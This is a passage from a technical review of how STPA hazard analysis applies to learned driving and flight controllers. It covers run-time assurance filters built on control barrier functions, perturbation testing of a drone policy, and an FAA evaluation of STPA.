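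- UCA-3: The emergency brake component does not provide the correct action signal.
- UCA-4: The kernel size or stride in a convolutional layer is too large.
- UCA-5: The network's estimate of the highest future reward differs from the true value.

Qi and colleagues say that ordinary STPA would easily find UCA-3 but not the errors in development. UCA-4 concerns the stride of a convolutional layer, which is how far the layer moves a small window, the kernel, at each step across an image. If the stride is too large, the layer may lose the detail needed to detect a distant pedestrian.

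That defect is a cause rather than a control action. The layer's kernel size is not a command to the brakes, and the entry gives no driving context. In ordinary STPA, the defect would go in a loss scenario in which the emergency brake acts too late because the layer extracts too little detail. UCA-5 is also a cause, since it describes an error in the controller's estimates.

A developer's choice of stride can be a control action, because STPA allows controllers to be people. The analyst would have to name the developer and the context, as in "The developer selects a stride of more than X pixels when the brake must respond to pedestrians only Y pixels tall." UCA-1 and UCA-2 could become proper UCAs in the same way.

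The resulting safety requirements are also general. For UCA-5, they include varying the training data, balancing new actions against ones that have worked, and reusing stored experience. Deep Q-networks commonly reuse stored experience anyway, and none of the requirements contains a value that a tester could check.

Kou and colleagues apply a similar approach, UniSTPA, to a Level 3 function that drives on highways using a modular end-to-end model. It covers five stages of the life cycle. They list 14 representative UCAs, 11 of which occur before deployment:

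| Stage | UCAs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | 2 | The training scenes omit vehicles weaving at highway ramps |
| Data preparation | 3 | Data processing does not resolve conflicts between sensors at high speed |
| Closed-loop training | 4 | Optimisation favours efficient cruising over safe merging |
| Verification | 2 | The validator misses conflicting trajectories in dense traffic |
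| Deployment | 3 | The system does not ask the driver to take over when it leaves its permitted conditions |

Some of these UCAs are decisions that someone could make differently, such as which scenes to include. Others are results, such as insufficient detection of small obstacles like road debris, a UCA in the training stage. Kou and colleagues trace this to too few examples, poor labels or an unsuitable network design. These causes are useful to know, but the poor detection is itself a cause of late or missing braking. The same researchers also classify inaccurate predictions of other drivers' lane changes as a timing error, although a prediction can be on time and still wrong.

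The 14 UCAs do not show that most hazards arise before deployment, because Kou and colleagues selected them to illustrate what UniSTPA adds.

### What the extensions gain

Both teams compare their method with ordinary STPA using their own qualitative ratings, and neither measured how much better it works. Qi and colleagues rate STPA's identification of hazards as partial and DeepSTPA's as comprehensive, but they rate STPA's cost and difficulty as low and DeepSTPA's as high. Their baseline is another team's STPA of an emergency brake, so the two methods were not compared on the same system. Kou and colleagues rate the cost of STPA and UniSTPA as equally high, so the two teams disagree about the cost of ordinary STPA.

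Qi and colleagues also rate STPA as a method for the operation phase, and Kou and colleagues rate it as one for later phases. These ratings contradict the *STPA Handbook*, which recommends starting at the earliest concept stage. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses STPA for software with machine learning partly because engineers can apply it early in development. Qi, Kou and their colleagues seem to confuse when engineers do the analysis with what they analyse. An STPA done at the concept stage can still cover only the car on the road and leave out the people who will train its network.

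The main reason to extend the analysis is that it leaves those people out. Suppose the car in the braking example confirms pedestrians late because its training data includes too few people in dark clothing. Engineers who study the car in operation may see the late confirmations, but the vehicle's control structure does not show who chose the data or who should have noticed the problem.

Adding the data team to the control structure makes that responsibility explicit. A UCA could then read: "The data team approves the training set when it contains fewer than X recordings of pedestrians in dark clothing at 40 m or more [H1]." The team can check the corresponding constraint, which also links safety requirements to data, as ISO/PAS 8800 requires. The diagram may reveal missing feedback, for example if nobody tells the data team how often the network misses pedestrians in dark clothing.

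Analysts can do this without a separate control loop for every network layer. They can write UCAs for the vehicle's commands and for decisions people make during development, and keep defects such as an excessive stride in the loss scenarios. That would avoid some of the extra work of DeepSTPA, but they would still need to train and test the network to find a suitable value for X.

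## Learned flight controllers: analysing the safety filter and testing the policy

Better training data makes dangerous commands rarer, but a neural network can still give one. Aerospace engineers therefore often add run-time assurance, an independent safety function that checks a controller's commands during operation and alters or replaces unsafe ones. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA to a neural network with such a function around it. The researchers, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners, describe their work as the first analysis of its kind.

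### A neural network as wingman

The analysis was meant to find design requirements for a hypothetical flight test, called Have Leash, before anyone built the system. A neural network trained by trial and error in simulation would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The wingman would stand in for an uncrewed aircraft but carry a test engineer and a safety pilot, who could take over at any time. The candidates for the wingman were a Learjet and the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Both can run experimental flight software within a restricted part of their flight envelope.

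Hobbs and colleagues list six hazards, which have their own numbering:

- H1: the aircraft violates minimum separation from other aircraft or terrain
- H2: the aircraft loses control
- H3: the aircraft leaves its permitted airspace
- H4: the aircraft manoeuvres so aggressively that it harms the pilot or exceeds structural limits
- H5: the aircraft does not keep its data until engineers can retrieve it
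- H6: the aircraft does not carry out the planned operations

The last two are included because the team counts a failed mission as a loss. The team would have to repeat a flight that recorded nothing, which would expose the crew to the risk again.

A command passes through four elements on its way to the control surfaces:

1. The network sends pitch, roll, speed and yaw commands to the run-time assurance filter.
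2. The filter passes them on if they keep the wingman clear of the lead aircraft and inside the geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted airspace. Otherwise it sends the closest safe commands.
3. The control selector forwards either the filtered commands or the safety pilot's commands.
4. The airframe carries them out and reports the state of both aircraft back to the controllers and the crew.

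An envelope monitor alongside this chain checks quantities such as angle of attack and airspeed, and switches the selector to the safety pilot if one exceeds its limit. The pilot's request to take over also goes through the monitor, so a fault in the monitor could block both routes to human control. Hobbs and colleagues record this as a UCA and require a faulty monitor to default to pilot control.

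The network, the filter and the monitor also depend on the same state reports. If the lead aircraft's reported position is wrong, the network may fly too close, and the filter may allow this because its calculation contains the same error. The analysis requires plausibility checks on the reports and relies on the safety pilot, who can look out of the window. An uncrewed wingman in service would have no pilot on board to make that visual check.

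### Unsafe commands on the first two links

The appendix to the analysis goes through the signals one at a time. These are the main entries for the first two links:

| Link | Type | Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network to filter | Provided | The network's command would cause H1, H2, H3 or H4 | Training ignored safety constraints | Penalise such behaviour in training, or train with a filter in place |
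| Network to filter | Not provided | The network sends no command | Fault in the network component | Output a default value and notify the pilot |
| Network to filter | Too early or too late | The command arrives at the wrong time [H2, H6] | The network is out of step with the filter and airframe | Use a common clock |
| Filter to selector | Provided | The filter's command causes H1, H2, H3 or H4 | A wrong position report, or a speed in feet per second where the selector expects knots | Check inputs for plausibility and match units |
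| Filter to selector | Not provided | The filter sends no command when separation or the geofence requires one [H1, H3] | No safe command exists, or the crew switches the filter on when the aircraft is already too close | Alert the pilot |
| Filter to selector | Too late | The filter's command comes too late to keep separation or stay inside the geofence [H1, H3] | The calculation overruns its time slot | Finish within part of the time slot |

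Neither link has an entry for a command that stops too soon or lasts too long, although these commands are continuous. One example would be a filter that stops correcting while the wingman is still closing on the lead.

The "provided" entries also state the outcome instead of the context, a mistake that Leveson and Thomas warn about. The entries omit the distance and speed at which a command becomes unsafe. The filter has to determine these to work, so its formula can supply them.

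### The filter's rule

For each safety constraint, the designers define a function h of the aircraft's state. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge. At every moment, the filter takes the network's requested command u_des and chooses the command u that solves:

minimise ‖u_des − u‖² subject to ḣᵢ + α(hᵢ) ≥ 0 for every constraint i

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the command u, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(h) = γh, the condition becomes ḣ ≥ −γh, so the remaining room can shrink no faster than at a rate proportional to how much is left. Engineers call h a control barrier function.

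Suppose the wingman is 100 m further from the lead than the minimum separation, and γ is 0.1 per second. The filter then allows a closing speed of at most 0.1 × 100 = 10 m/s. If the network requests 15 m/s, the filter sends 10 m/s, the closest permitted value. A request for 8 m/s would pass unchanged. The limit falls to 5 m/s when the wingman is 50 m beyond the minimum separation, and to zero at the minimum separation.

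This gives the UCA a context an engineer can test: "The network provides a command to close on the lead aircraft at more than 10 m/s when 100 m of spare separation remain [H1]."

The example assumes that the filter can set the closing speed directly, but an aircraft needs time to slow down. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this by including velocity in the barrier function. The factor of 0.1 comes from the paper's simulations. If the same factor applies to distance and to velocity, the condition on the closing motion becomes ḧ + 0.2ḣ + 0.01h ≥ 0, where ḧ is the rate at which ḣ changes. For a wingman closing at a steady 15 m/s, the filter would start to intervene with 300 m to spare. At 200 m, it would require the closing speed to fall by at least 1 m/s every second.

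A filter can satisfy its own rule and still give an unsafe command. When Molnar and colleagues simulated this version at a geofence, the filter slowed the aircraft until it stopped in front of the boundary. This kept the aircraft inside its airspace, but an aeroplane falls if it stops in the air. The barrier function did not include the roll angle, so the filter could not make the aircraft turn. They fixed this with a more complex function that also covers turning. In STPA terms, the first version avoided H3 by causing H2, so the filter needs its own UCAs.

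### What the analysis changed

Working through the signals led Hobbs and colleagues to add six to the control structure. They call all six feedback, though two carry settings from the crew to the filter and the network. The other four carry the network's status and the selector's current choice to the crew, and the network's and filter's data to the recorder.

They also found that the crew would need to change the geofence during the flight as conditions on the test range changed. The barrier rule protects only an aircraft that starts inside the safe region, so if the engineer enters a boundary that the aircraft has already crossed, or is about to cross at high speed, there may be no safe command left. The team therefore added a validity check on the aircraft's distance from the boundary and from the lead, and placed it at the crew's interface so that a bad value never reaches the filter.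 They also recorded a previously unstated assumption that the boundary changes only while the safety pilot is flying.

Hobbs and colleagues set four groups of requirements for the filter. It must correct network commands that would break separation or cross the geofence, and its own manoeuvres must respect the limits of the aircraft and the pilot. It must intervene only when necessary. If it fails or cannot find a safe command, the crew must follow a contingency plan, which for some faults means an automatic switch to the safety pilot. They left the numerical values for later, including how often the filter may miss an unsafe command or correct a safe one.

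The filter does not enforce the "soft" safety constraints, which the network learns through penalties in training and the safety pilot monitors in flight. One is to avoid staying in the lead aircraft's jet wash, which can cause a loss of control, although flying through it briefly may be harmless. Another is to keep the wingman's nose at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail when the two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other. The filter could therefore steer the wingman away from a collision and into the jet wash, and one requirement is that the safety pilot must know about this possibility.

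All of this is design work, and no aircraft flew. Hobbs and colleagues say the requirements are at an early stage. They assumed daylight, good visibility, no other nearby traffic apart from a photo aircraft, and a lead aircraft flying a planned manoeuvre.

### Later simulations and flights

Molnar and colleagues took a step towards such a test by simulating the X-62 with a neural network at the controls. In one scenario, their filter made the aircraft avoid a collision with another aircraft. The simulation was set to end if the aircraft exceeded limits such as its maximum angle of attack. The filter's mathematics did not guarantee that the aircraft would stay within those limits, and the team kept it within them by tuning the filter's parameters.

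A related filter has since flown on the real aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports five flights in September 2024, in which the X-62 completed all 14 planned test points. A human pilot, rather than a neural network, flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits. Unlike the filter in the Have Leash analysis, this one mixed the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and gave the backup more weight as the aircraft approached a limit.

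The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and geofence, but it exceeded the load limit of 4 g by fractions of a g. The filter never commanded more than 4 g. The aircraft overshot because the filter's model simplified how the aircraft responds. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin or using a better model. They leave collision avoidance with other aircraft, the central hazard in Have Leash, to future work.

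### Searching a drone's policy for unsafe behaviour

The Have Leash analysis treats the network as a black box that may send any command. The only cause it gives for a dangerous command is training that ignored safety constraints. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a method that concentrates on the network's behaviour. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The network learns a policy, a rule that turns each observation into an action.

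Some analysts argue that a learned flight policy has no separate parts to draw in a control structure, so they divide the mission into subtasks. For a simulated quadcopter that delivers packages in a forest, they use three: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The network trains on the whole mission, but the analysts test it on each subtask separately. They then add disturbances such as wind, sensor noise or slow motors, and look for unsafe behaviour in the recorded flights. They use what they find in further training.

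The published results cover obstacle avoidance, with wind and the arrangement of trees as the disturbances. The four UCAs are that the drone does not avoid an obstacle, avoids one that is not there, avoids it too late, or avoids it too weakly. "Obstacle avoidance" is a task and not a command, so these UCAs could apply to almost any drone. The tests provide the detail. The drone started on one side of a tree and had to reach a point on the other side:

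| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures at 9 m/s mainly to corrections that were too weak or too strong. They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s and around obstacles like those in training.

The data do not support that conclusion. Each test case had 20 runs, so 95% means one failure. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate at 4.5 m/s is about 75% to almost 100%. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate of 83%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 100 fails, the team would need about 300 runs without a failure. The drop between 4.5 and 9 m/s is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it, but there were no tests in between to show where it begins.

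Success is also the wrong measure for this hazard, because the drone came too close to obstacles in runs that counted as successes. The team's first safety constraint requires the drone to stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles, and it broke this constraint in those runs even without wind. With a cluster of three trees, again in still air, it came too close several times and the success rate fell to 90%. The hazard, as the team defines it, therefore occurred in the mildest conditions they tested.

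They responded by adding stages of increasing wind to the training and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. The paper does not give the results of this retraining, so it does not show that feeding the analysis back into training makes the drone safer.

### Constraining the command or testing the network

A safety filter works whatever the network does, including things it never did in testing. But it covers only the hazards that someone has encoded as a barrier function, and it depends on accurate position data and a good enough model of the aircraft. Perturbation tests can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to forbid, such as steering too hard in a gust, but they give no protection in flight and little evidence about conditions outside the tests.

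A safety filter would suit the drone's clearest defect, since a minimum distance of 0.25 m is easy to write as a barrier function. Wind would be harder to handle, because the flight model that Singletary and colleagues used leaves it out, and a small drone in a 9 m/s wind would probably need a filter that accounts for it.

The plan for Have Leash uses both approaches. The crew would first test the filter with a scripted controller in place of the network. They would then fly one network trained without the filter and one trained with it. Counting the filter's corrections to each network would show whether training with the filter makes a network rely on it.

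### The FAA's evaluation of STPA

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) compares STPA with the methods that aviation authorities already accept, which neither the Have Leash analysis nor RL-STPA did. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored this broader study. About 20 experts from the FAA, NASA, the European and Brazilian aviation authorities and the International Civil Aviation Organization learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard safety process. They found out which problems had come up in service only after they had finished their analysis.

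The experts found real flaws that independent teams using the standard methods had missed. All who answered said STPA was better at identifying critical assumptions about automation and human behaviour, and the group recommended adding it to safety assessments. Most also believed it would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, though they were judging with hindsight.

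The findings come from surveys and short exercises, not from a full certification project, and they are not official positions of the agencies. Thomas, the first author, also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*. The strongest evidence in the report is an older case from Rolls-Royce, where engineers applied STPA to an engine control system that had passed its reviews and flown for two years. They found 30 further causes of unsafe behaviour. Similar systems that regulators approved without STPA later twice shut down both engines unexpectedly during operation, as the analysis had predicted.

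That case involved conventional software, and none of the evaluation's main findings is specific to neural networks. According to the report, the FAA has no guidance yet for companies that want to submit an STPA, and no specific criteria for its staff to review one. A company that wanted to certify a learned flight controller based on an STPA would have to work out with the regulator what would be sufficient.
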